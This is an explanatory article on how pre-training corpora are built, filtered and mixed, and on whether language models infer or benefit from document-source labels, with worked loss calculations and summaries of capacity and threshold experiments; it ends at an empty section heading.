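# Mixed pre-training data and whether language models learn to condition on document source

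## What a pre-training corpus contains and what a source label is

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a large language model. Developers feed the model trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjust it until it predicts each word well from the words before it. The text comes from encyclopedias, forums, newspapers, fan-fiction archives, research papers and software repositories, and varies widely in style, accuracy and purpose. Developers usually leave out source labels, which record where each document came from, so a page from a medical reference work and a page from a joke forum reach the model in the same form. Researchers study how much this omission hurts the model, how much of the missing information it can infer from the wording alone, and what changes when developers attach the source during training.

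### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that almost any task on text can be written as an opening whose continuation performs the task.

Take the sentence "Tim Cook runs Apple", and count each word as one token. Suppose that a model, given "Tim", assigns "Cook" a probability of 1/4. Given "Tim Cook" it assigns "runs" 1/8, and given "Tim Cook runs" it assigns "Apple" 1/2. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69. Their average, 1.39, is the cross-entropy loss. For a text with T predicted tokens the general form is

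loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens).

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here e^1.39, or about 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 13.2 for an ordinary model of 1.6 billion parameters on web text held back from training.

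The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so when a document in the corpus contains a false sentence, the model lowers its loss by predicting that sentence. Low perplexity is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do after training. Two of the 1.6-billion-parameter models that Gao and colleagues trained had perplexities of 12.9 and 13.3, a clear gap for such experiments, but both averaged 56.7% on the same ten benchmark tasks.

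### From web crawl to corpus

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, an open archive of website snapshots that has run since 2007. *CCNet* (2019), an early paper on turning the archive into training data, describes monthly snapshots that contain the raw page, the extracted text and a metadata file for each page. At this stage, every page has a recorded URL.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the corpus C4, reported that the monthly crawl produced around 20 terabytes of text. Most of it was menus, error messages, duplicated passages and gibberish rather than natural language, so developers clean it in stages.

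Extraction pulls the readable text out of the page's code, and the choice of extraction tool can make a sizeable difference to the trained model's performance. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on the text that Common Crawl supplies ready-made with models trained on text from two stricter extraction tools. On a 22-task score where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7, and those trained on text from the stricter tools scored 24.1 and 24.5.

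Filtering discards unwanted pages, and deduplication removes repeated text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists how many documents remained after each step. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering left 38.8 billion by dropping pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols, internal repetition or stock spam phrases, or were not in English. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, left 9.8 billion. The last step removed long passages that recurred across the corpus and left 9.7 billion documents, just under 4% of the starting number.

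Deduplication removes some information about sources. When the same text appears on many sites, the developers of Olmo 3 keep the most recently crawled copy, and Penedo and colleagues keep one at random, so the surviving address is only one of the text's several correct sources. Deduplication can also lower quality. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated 96 snapshots against one another, which removed up to 90% of the oldest ones. For a snapshot from 2013, they then trained one model on the tenth that survived and another on the removed part, after deduplicating that part by itself. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving tenth contained more advertisements and keyword lists, and the researchers switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately.

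Four corpora made in this way recur in the experiments on source labels.

- C4 comes from the crawl of April 2019 and a set of hand-written rules. It keeps only lines that end in punctuation, for instance, and drops any page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually mean program code. The result is about 750 gigabytes of English.
- RefinedWeb applies stricter filtering and deduplication to Common Crawl and adds no hand-picked sources. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that models trained on it could match models trained on curated collections.
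- DCLM starts from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, applies RefinedWeb's rules, and then keeps the 10% of documents that a classifier scores highest. The final corpus, whose full name is DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens.
- FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3-trillion-token part of the larger corpus FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational.

These corpora are still the reference points. *FLUX* (2026) proposes a better cleaning procedure and compares it with DCLM and FineWeb. It argues that DCLM loses good passages in noisy documents because it keeps or discards each document whole.

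"Quality" has a narrower meaning in such work than in ordinary speech, and neither of the two filters described here checks whether a page is accurate. Li and colleagues trained the DCLM classifier to distinguish good examples from ordinary ones. The good examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the ordinary ones were a random sample of filtered web pages. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching at school level. A classifier then learned to predict these grades, and the dataset kept pages with a predicted grade of 3 or above.

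Filtering affects which kinds of text a model predicts well. The models that Penedo and colleagues trained on FineWeb had lower perplexity on broad web collections, Reddit and 4chan, while those trained on FineWeb-Edu had lower perplexity on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. Developers filter because it can improve a model's performance. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Part of the reason may be that junk data, text with almost no knowledge the model can learn and reuse, can reduce what a model retains from the good documents.

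### The mixture that remains

The corpus is still very mixed after cleaning. The final training mix of *Olmo 3* is, by tokens, 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% program code. Mathematical web pages make up 2.6%, research papers in their original typesetting code 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

The web share is itself a mixture, even after a strict filter that keeps only the text a classifier places in the top tenth. Gao and colleagues listed the fifty largest web domains in DCLM, a domain being the part of an address that names the site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The top five are, in order, Wikipedia, the programming forum Stack Overflow, *The Guardian*, the user-written slang dictionary Urban Dictionary and the archive FanFiction.net. A parenting forum, a site for video-game guides, Fox News and Al Jazeera appear further down the list.

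Their main illustration is a single subject, the Apple executive Tim Cook, as he appears in four kinds of document:

- a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore")
- a biography ("Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple")
- an interview
- a financial report

After the word "Tim", each kind of document makes different continuations likely. A reader who sees the top of the page knows which kind it is and adjusts what to expect and how seriously to take it. A model that gets only the text must spread its probability over all four kinds until the wording shows which kind it is. The loss also gives each token of the meme the same weight as each token of the biography.

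Sources vary widely in size. In DCLM, the top 0.2% of domains, each with roughly a thousand documents or more, contain 41.6% of the documents. The top 2%, each with more than about a hundred, contain 65.1%, and the other 98% contain the rest. Even the largest domain, Wikipedia, has only 0.256% of the documents, and the fifty largest together have about 4%. A model therefore trains on enough documents from a moderately large set of sites to learn what is typical of each, but on very few from each of the many other sites.

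### Provenance and labels

Provenance is where a document came from, meaning its website, author, date or collection. A document has provenance whether or not the model receives that information. A label is any metadata that developers attach to a document in training, and a source label is one that gives the document's provenance, most often its web domain or full URL.

Many labels describe a document without identifying its source. A quality score of 4 out of 5 is a classifier's rating of a page. A topic label such as "politics" describes a subject that a newspaper and a conspiracy site may both cover. The distinction matters because a model could benefit from a label for reasons unrelated to the source. Experiments with several kinds of label can show whether the benefit comes from knowing the source.

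Developers mostly have information about each document's source but leave it out. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) observe in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that conventional preprocessing discards source, author, date and topic, although some corpora keep a good deal of metadata. FineWeb-Edu, for example, stores a URL and a quality score for each document. The Olmo 3 developers went further and sorted their web pages into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, to decide how much of each to include. Text extraction probably also removes some clues to a page's source, since the site's name often appears in the menus, headers and footers that extraction tools cut.

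Restoring a document's source label is technically easy. Metadata conditioning places the label before the document and trains the model to predict the document's text given the label. Gao and colleagues use web domains as labels for most of training, then train without labels so that the model also works on unlabeled text.

### Three separate questions

People who say that a model "knows where its information comes from" may mean any of three things, each with a different kind of evidence.

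For the model to detect the source, its internal state would have to differ consistently between a passage from the biography of Tim Cook and the meme. The model might carry this information without using it.

A model's output may change with the source. It might continue the opening of a financial report with revenue figures and the opening of a meme with a joke. It might also answer a quiz question better when the prompt begins with the address of a trivia site. These effects can be large and useful without any judgement about reliability, because a model can imitate tabloids and encyclopedias well without determining which of them is right.

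To test whether a model believes some sources more than others, suppose that the corpus contains two contradictory claims about Tim Cook, one from a reliable biography and one from an unreliable meme. After training, someone asks the model a plain question that doesn't mention a source. The model believes the biography more, in this sense, if it gives the biography's answer more often than the difference in frequency between the two claims would explain. Testing whether the model can detect or imitate a source doesn't settle this, because a model could recognise the meme and continue it in the right style, but still absorb its claims as readily as those of the biography.

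### How experiments test a model

Most of the measurements behind these questions are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A zero-shot prompt contains only the test question, while a five-shot prompt first gives five other questions with their correct answers. The model's parameters stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the prompt. The examples show the model what form an answer should take. They also give it more text from which to infer what kind of document it is in, so the choice of format matters more for this subject than for most. The effect varies by task. An ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues trained averaged 46.7% over nine tasks in both formats. With the five examples, its score on common-sense questions rose from 42.3% to 45.1%, but its score on predicting the last word of a passage fell from 33.0% to 30.6%.

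Small models limit such comparisons. *Olmo 3* notes that models trained with little computing power score no better than chance on many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests. The controlled experiments on source labels mostly use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, because each comparison requires training a new model from scratch. There is some evidence that results from small models carry over to larger ones. Li and colleagues ranked ten ways of curating data at several model sizes, and found that the results for models of 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those for models of 7 billion, while the results at 3 billion had a correlation of 0.98. But this evidence covers only filtering methods and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish whether the effects of source labels carry over to much larger models.

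Benchmarks measure a model's output. To find out what the model detects, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They run the model on documents whose source is known, save the activations from one layer, train the probe to predict the source from them, and test it on new documents. If the probe does clearly better than chance, the activations contain information about the source. But the model may not use that information when it produces its next token, and the probe may be relying on topic or vocabulary, which also differ between sites. The DCLM filter, which uses little more than words and pairs of words, already separates one kind of page from another without a language model. A convincing experiment therefore compares the probe with a simple classifier like that one, or uses documents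 that match in topic and differ only in source.

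## What mixed-quality data costs a model

The harm a mixed corpus does to a model is hard to measure on real web text, because nobody knows how many facts the text contains or how often each one appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of imaginary people, trained models on them from scratch and calculated each model's knowledge capacity, the number of bits of factual knowledge it stores. Then they mixed junk data in with the biographies and measured the capacity again.

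### Measuring knowledge in bits

Each imaginary person's biography gives a name, a pronoun, a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study and an employer. It also gives the city where the person works, which adds no information because it follows from the employer. A program writes the biography as six English sentences in random order, with 50 templates for each sentence, so the model almost never sees the same text twice.

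The program picks every detail at random from a fixed list, so the amount of information can be calculated exactly. There are 67,200 possible dates of birth, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. That gives about 2^47.6 combinations, so one person's details contain 47.6 bits.

Models usually learn the facts imperfectly, and the measure has to give partial credit. For N people and a model with P parameters, Allen-Zhu and Li define the capacity per parameter as

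capacity = [N × log₂(N₀ / e^(p₁)) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^(p₂))] / P.

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details. p₁ is the model's total loss on the tokens of a name, averaged over people, and p₂ is the same for the details. Only tokens that carry facts count, so predicting stock phrases like "was born on" adds no bits. If a model guesses the details at random, p₂ = ln S₀ and the second term is zero. If it predicts them all perfectly, p₂ = 0 and the second term contributes the full 47.6 bits per person. With a million people, a perfect model gets another 7.3 bits per person from having learned which of the possible names are in use, for a total of about 55 million bits.

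The formula's numerator is approximately a lower bound on the information in the model's parameters. The facts are random, so the model can't infer them from anything else, and its parameters must be able to take a different setting for every set of biographies the program might have produced.

When training showed each fact 1,000 times, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through a web crawl can provide a million exposures of a famous fact and very few of an obscure one. The models could also use most of the knowledge they stored. After some further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer most of the questions about the other half for which they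 had learned the facts.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the information in English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined. If they are right, a model of that size has room for Wikipedia, and whether it learns Wikipedia depends on the rest of the training data.

### Seven parts junk to one part useful text

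In the junk experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of the training tokens from biographies they wanted the model to learn and the other seven eighths from biographies of 100 million other imaginary people. There were so many junk people that each one rarely appeared more than a few times in the shorter runs, far too seldom for the model to learn much about them. The researchers still showed the model each useful fact 100 times, which made training eight times as long as without junk, and they counted only the useful knowledge.

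Capacity fell by a factor of up to 20. Longer training recovered much of the loss. With 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures of each useful fact, capacity was lower by factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.3. These factors all use the same point of comparison, the model that had 100 exposures and no junk, which makes the last of them look milder than it is. Converting them into bits per parameter shows the difference:

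| Exposures of each useful fact | No junk | Seven eighths junk | Seven eighths junk, special token on useful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | not reported | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | not reported | 0.67 | not reported |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | not reported |

After 1,000 exposures, the model trained with junk stored about 0.77 bits per parameter, while a model trained for 1,000 exposures without junk stored 2, about 2.6 times as much. This gap remained even though the run with junk was 80 times as long as the run with 100 exposures and no junk.

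The harm came from text full of details that hardly ever recurred, not from the quantity of other text. In a control experiment, the seven eighths came from biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times in different wording, and capacity for the useful facts did not fall.

The useful and junk biographies also used the same templates and drew names from the same pool, so only the particular name could reveal which group a person belonged to. One plausible explanation for the loss is that every junk biography pushes the parameters towards facts that won't come up again, which partly undoes what the model has learned about the useful people. The experiment doesn't test this mechanism directly.

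The last column of the table shows what happened when Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography and changed nothing else. At 100 exposures the 20-fold loss shrank to 2-fold, and at 300 exposures capacity matched that of the model with 100 exposures and no junk. The token had no built-in meaning, so the model had to learn from the data that the text after it was worth storing. Marking the junk with its own token also worked, which suggests that the label helps by letting the model separate the two kinds of text and doesn't have to be a sign of quality.

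Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and they propose adding domain names to all pre-training text. They expect models to learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. Their experiment tested a much simpler case, in which a single token marked all of the useful text and none of the junk. There are millions of real web domains, and most contain both good and bad pages, so the gain from adding domain names to real corpora has to be measured separately.

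### Thresholds for learning anything at all

Most of what surrounds Wikipedia in a real corpus is ordinary web text rather than random noise, and a model learns grammar, common sense and much else from it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this case by mixing synthetic biographies into FineWeb-Edu. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and tested whether each model exactly completed sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

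The models tended to learn either almost none of the biographies or a large share of them. In one series, models with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. Averaged over three training runs, their accuracy was 0.4%, the same as random guessing, when biographies made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the tokens. It was 0.8% when biographies made up 25%, 7.3% at 30%, and 58.1% at 45%. Models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many people to learn, stayed near zero accuracy up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%.

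Model size had a similar effect. With the share of biographies fixed, accuracy stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose to over 60% once they passed a threshold size. This threshold was higher when the share of biographies was smaller. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in simple calculation tasks, such as working out the slope of a line between two points.

Extra training did little to help below the threshold. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long on data that was 20% biographies, so each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy remained near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained without any web text, had needed only 1,000 exposures to reach capacity. The number of exposures therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether a model learns a fact.

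Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds as the result of dividing a limited capacity between two kinds of text. Let r be the share of biographies in the corpus and p the frequency of each fact within them. One more bit of capacity spent on facts lowers the total loss by r × p, and this value stays constant until the model has stored every fact. For web text, they assume that loss falls with the capacity m spent on it as C + A × m^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. This is the usual form in studies of how models improve with size. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the total loss by

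(1 − r) × A × α × m^(−(α+1)).

This is large when m is small and shrinks as m grows. To minimize total loss, a model should use its capacity on web text until the next bit there is worth less than r × p, and only then use any on the facts. A small model that runs out of capacity before that point does best by learning no biographies, even if it has room to store all of them.

The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model of capacity M learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, each group appearing at a different frequency, and looked for the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. They measured an exponent of 1.152, compared with the 1.283 predicted from how loss on FineWeb-Edu fell with model size. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth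 as often.

The researchers also looked for the pattern in existing models, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata. They had no way to count how often each fact appeared in these models' training data, so they used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia article as a proxy. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the relationship was roughly a power law. But the slopes differed between families, and page views are only a loose guide to how often a fact appears on the web. When the researchers used the trend to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to over 3 trillion parameters. This evidence supports the general direction of the theory much better than it supports any particular exponent.

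Both of their proposed remedies make each fact more frequent without increasing the biographies' share of the corpus. The first is to discard some biographies at random. When biographies made up 20% of the corpus and covered all 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was 0.4%. Accuracy rose to 37.5% with a random half of the people and 39.8% with 56% of them. With 62.5%, accuracy fell to 1.2% because each fact was again too rare.

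The second remedy restates facts compactly. Gu and colleagues added short lines containing only a name, a date of birth and an occupation to a collection of real Wikipedia biographies. Lines amounting to 10% of the collection's tokens increased the model's score fourfold, and lines amounting to 30% increased the number of learned facts 20-fold. Discarding half of these biographies instead increased that number fourfold. Both remedies kept general performance within the limits the researchers had set, but the first abandons many facts, and the second requires someone to decide in advance which facts matter.

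The junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments probably does its damage in a different way. On Gu and colleagues' account, a detail that appears once or twice in the corpus is worth almost no capacity, so an ideal learner would ignore the people described in the junk and lose nothing. The 20-fold loss looks more like slow learning, and it shrank with longer training, while the thresholds barely moved. A label that separates useful text from junk could speed up learning in Allen-Zhu and Li's case, but the capacity account gives no reason to expect it to help a model that is too small for its mixture.

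### What synthetic biographies leave out

The experiments are precise because their facts are random, independent and uniform. Real facts are related. For example, someone who teaches at a French university probably speaks French. A model can use such regularities to store knowledge in fewer bits or to guess what it never learned, so a capacity in bits doesn't convert into a number of real facts. Real collections also mix easy facts with hard ones and common facts with rare ones, which Gu and colleagues expect to make the thresholds less sharp. A model's knowledge of the whole collection may improve smoothly while each fact has its own threshold.

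Allen-Zhu and Li's junk is also an extreme case, because it has exactly the same form as the useful text. A page of spam or a list of product codes usually looks different from an encyclopedia entry within a few words. How much real junk harms a model may depend on how easily the model can distinguish it from useful text.

The biggest gap is that these experiments don't show whether models prefer accurate sources. No two biographies contradict each other, and a fact counts as "useful" if it recurs often enough to learn, so a falsehood copied across thousands of websites would also count. The results do show that models learn frequent facts more readily than rare ones and that a label can strengthen this tendency.

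The small scale of these experiments also limits the evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li's main results come from models of up to half a billion parameters. Gu and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but used only a billion tokens and 10,000 biographies.

### What filtering recovers and what it removes

Developers usually handle mixed quality by discarding the worst documents. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared filters by training 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens selected in different ways. The average score over nine benchmarks was 51.6% with lightly cleaned web text, 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and 55.1% with the DCLM filter.

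Part of this gain comes from changing the mix of topics and formats rather than from the quality of individual pages. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages by 24 topics, such as health or history, and by 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. A filter for educational value picks more science pages and fewer shopping pages. The researchers copied the proportions of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces, without using its scores for individual pages, and kept up to 84% of its benefit. The DCLM filter's proportions alone worked much less well, which suggests that this filter also selects for other features of individual pages.

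The FineWeb-Edu filter, which favors educational text, raised scores on school science questions but lowered them on two tests of everyday common sense, from 57.5% to 56.0% on HellaSwag and from 71.3% to 69.9% on PIQA. The data mixture that worked best for HellaSwag contained more pages on home, hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials. A filter designed around school subjects tends to remove such pages.

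Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined the loss of variety more closely. They studied filters that, like DCLM's, use a classifier trained on a small reference set of good documents. In principle, the classifier's score rises with the ratio

probability of the document in the reference set ÷ probability of the document on the ordinary web.

A document can score poorly because it is unlike the reference set or because it is too similar to other documents. A well-written page of a very common kind scores poorly for the second reason.

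In their experiments with models of 350 million parameters, stricter filtering generally raised scores on the easier questions in ARC. But for most reference sets, the model's loss on the reference documents fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did. The researchers also split one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. Strict filtering improved the model's predictions for the top part and sharply worsened them for the bottom part, which most resembled ordinary web pages. The researchers conclude that such filters work mainly by removing bad text, and that what they measure as quality is closer to similarity of style or subject.

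Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer may have to train on it repeatedly. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that ten passes through a sample of DCLM gave better benchmark results than one pass through ten times as much text from the more loosely filtered RefinedWeb. This held for models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, but only after they increased weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation. They expect the advantage to disappear when data is much scarcer than computing power.

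### Changing the proportions

A developer can also keep all kinds of text and change how much the model sees of each. Researchers call this domain reweighting, where a "domain" is any group of documents, not necessarily a website. *Olmo 3*'s developers, for example, grouped web pages by topic and quality. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that documents don't naturally belong to domains, so someone has to choose the groups. Groups that make sense to people may not match the distinctions that matter for training the model.

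Once the groups exist, the problem has a simple statement, which *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) sets out. With K groups and weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1, the model trains on documents from the distribution

p(x) = Σ wₖ × p(x | group k),

and the task is to find the weights that give the best model. One method gives more weight to groups on which the model's loss is furthest above that of a reference model. Another trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a curve that predicts performance from the weights, and picks the mixture with the best prediction.

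Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* how they used the second method in developing Olmo 3. In a test with 64 groups and models of 1 billion parameters, their best mixture improved results on benchmark tasks by 12.0% over a mixture in proportion to the groups' natural sizes, and reached the same final performance in about a third of the training steps. Gains from adjusting the mixture can add to those from filtering. When Wettig and colleagues adjusted topics and formats and then applied the FineWeb-Edu filter within each group, the average score rose from 54.2% to 56.2%, and the HellaSwag score rose from 56.0% to 62.5%. Much of the filter's harm to common-sense performance evidently came from the proportions of topics and formats in the data it kept.

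Gu and colleagues' thresholds are a reason for caution about the small models in this method. If a small model learns nothing from a source at any reasonable weight, researchers can't use it to predict how much a large model would gain from that source. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of mixtures by models of 1 million parameters didn't reliably predict their ranking at 1 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.9 for models of 15 million parameters or more. But these correlations are based on average performance over 52 tasks, so they could be high even if small models learned nothing about rare facts.

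A developer can also increase the share of a small source such as Wikipedia only so far, because the text eventually runs out and repeating it too often makes the model worse. Chen and colleagues therefore capped repetition in the calculation, which changed the recommended mixture considerably.

### The case for keeping low-quality text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training runs limited by computing power, with more text than the model can use. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied the case where text is the limit. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters to it, and trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample and the loosest kept about half.

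With little computing power, the unfiltered text was the worst choice for training. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually became the best, giving a lower average loss on three collections of cleaner text than any of the five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text never overtook most of the filtered versions.

The researchers then added junk text they had made themselves. Random strings of letters hurt small models but did less harm to larger ones. Real web pages with their words shuffled helped. A 330-million-parameter model trained on the sample plus twice as much shuffled text eventually did better than one trained on the sample alone. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

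These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text selected by RefinedWeb's filter only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. The estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and their main measure was average loss, which could improve without the model learning more rare facts.

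They also don't claim that all bad text is harmless. They expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough. To see how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions in four subjects and asked a language model to judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. The check was brief and covered textbook subjects, where errors are probably rarer than in politics or health advice.

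Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text with components that don't interfere with those it uses for good text. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, if inputs from different sources are perfectly separable. This would also help reconcile their findings with the junk experiment, because random letters are obviously different from prose, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's junk biographies had the same form as the useful ones.

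In the shuffled-text experiment, the model trained with shuffled pages had the lower loss over whole documents, but it had no advantage on the first token. At that point there is no earlier text to indicate whether the page will be in normal order. A label before the first word would provide this information, which the model otherwise has to infer from the words that follow.

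## How a model infers the source from the text alone

A model trained without source labels is not told where a document came from, but the wording usually gives some evidence. A page that opens with a person's full name and date of birth is probably from a reference work, and one that opens with "does anyone know" is probably from a forum. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how to use such evidence, so researchers can compare trained models with an ideal predictor.

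### The mixture formula

Suppose that every document comes from one source, f, and that the model has read some opening words, the context. The correct probability of the next token is then

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context),

where the sum runs over all the sources. The first factor is the probability of the token if the document comes from source f. The second is the probability that the document does come from f, given the words so far. These second factors, one for each source, make up the posterior over sources. By Bayes' rule, each is proportional to

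p(f) × p(context | f),

the source's share of the corpus multiplied by the probability that it would produce this context. A source therefore has more weight in the prediction if it is common or if the context is typical of it. Accuracy does not appear in the formula. A site that is usually wrong has as much influence as an equally common site that is usually right, if the context fits both equally well.

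In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the formula to describe a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit text. They point out that whoever writes the context controls the posterior, so a few Reddit-like sentences could push a model into imitating Reddit.

Training pushes a model towards this formula. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves that, for any fixed context, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the tokens that could follow. If the text comes from a mixture of sources, those true probabilities are the sum above. The proof holds for any kind of network, so it can't show that a particular network is able to learn the optimum.

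It also concerns only the model's output. A network might produce nearly the same numbers by learning directly which words tend to follow which phrases, without keeping a list of sources, calculating a probability for each or adding up the products.

### A worked example

Imagine a corpus with two sources, an encyclopedia that supplies 10% of the text and a forum that supplies 90%. At some point in a document, the probability that a certain word comes next is 0.6 if the document is from the encyclopedia and 0.05 if it is from the forum. Suppose the document is from the encyclopedia and the word does come next. The losses below are in bits (base-2 logarithms).

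With no evidence about the source, the best prediction is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105, which gives a loss of 3.25 bits. Suppose the preceding text contains a phrase that is ten times more likely in the encyclopedia than in the forum and doesn't otherwise affect the next word. The odds in favour of the encyclopedia rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 0.53, and the prediction rises to 0.34. A second phrase that is equally informative and independent of the first raises the odds to 100:9.

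| Evidence about the source | Probability of the encyclopedia | Probability of the word | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.105 | 3.25 |
| One telling phrase | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| Two telling phrases | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Source label | 1 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

A label would reduce the loss on this word by 2.51 bits if the model had no other evidence, by 0.82 bits after one phrase and by 0.11 bits after two. It can also make a single prediction worse. If the document were from the forum and the same word came next, a label would lower the word's probability from 0.105 to 0.05 and raise the loss from 3.25 bits to 4.32. Over many documents, the reductions in loss outweigh the increases for a predictor that uses the label correctly.

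### What a label is worth on average

Castillo and colleagues state the general rule. Let C be the context, Y the text that follows and F the label. Without the label, the lowest average loss that any model can reach is H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the continuation given the context. With the label it is H(Y | C, F). The average saving is therefore

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F),

the conditional mutual information between the label and the continuation, given the context. The labels in Castillo and colleagues' own model describe features of the upcoming text rather than its source, but the rule is the same for both. The saving is zero if the context already identifies the source, or if every source would continue the text in the same way.

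The saving also can't exceed H(F | C), the uncertainty about the source that remains after reading the context. On average this uncertainty never increases as the context gets longer, though it can in a particular document. In the example, the first telling phrase moved the odds from 1:9 to nearly even, so an ideal reader became less certain of the source.

Over a whole document, the source label can save at most log₂(1 / p(f)) bits, which is 3.32 bits for a page from a source that makes up a tenth of the corpus. In the two-source corpus, this limit averages 0.47 bits per document. Even with a million equally common websites, the label could save no more than about 20 bits per document, or 0.02 bits per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound of the same form from theoretical work on mixtures, in which the error is at most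 log(N)/τ for N components and a context of τ tokens. Most of the extra bits needed without the label therefore tend to fall on the opening words. A full URL can save more than a source label because it often contains words from the page's title as well as the site's name.

These limits apply to a predictor that has already learned how each source writes, not to how much a label can help during learning. The special token in Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment carried only about half a bit per biography, yet it raised the model's knowledge capacity tenfold at 100 exposures. Better guesses about the source can't account for a gain that large, so the token must have changed what the model learned from the biographies.

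### How closely trained networks match the ideal

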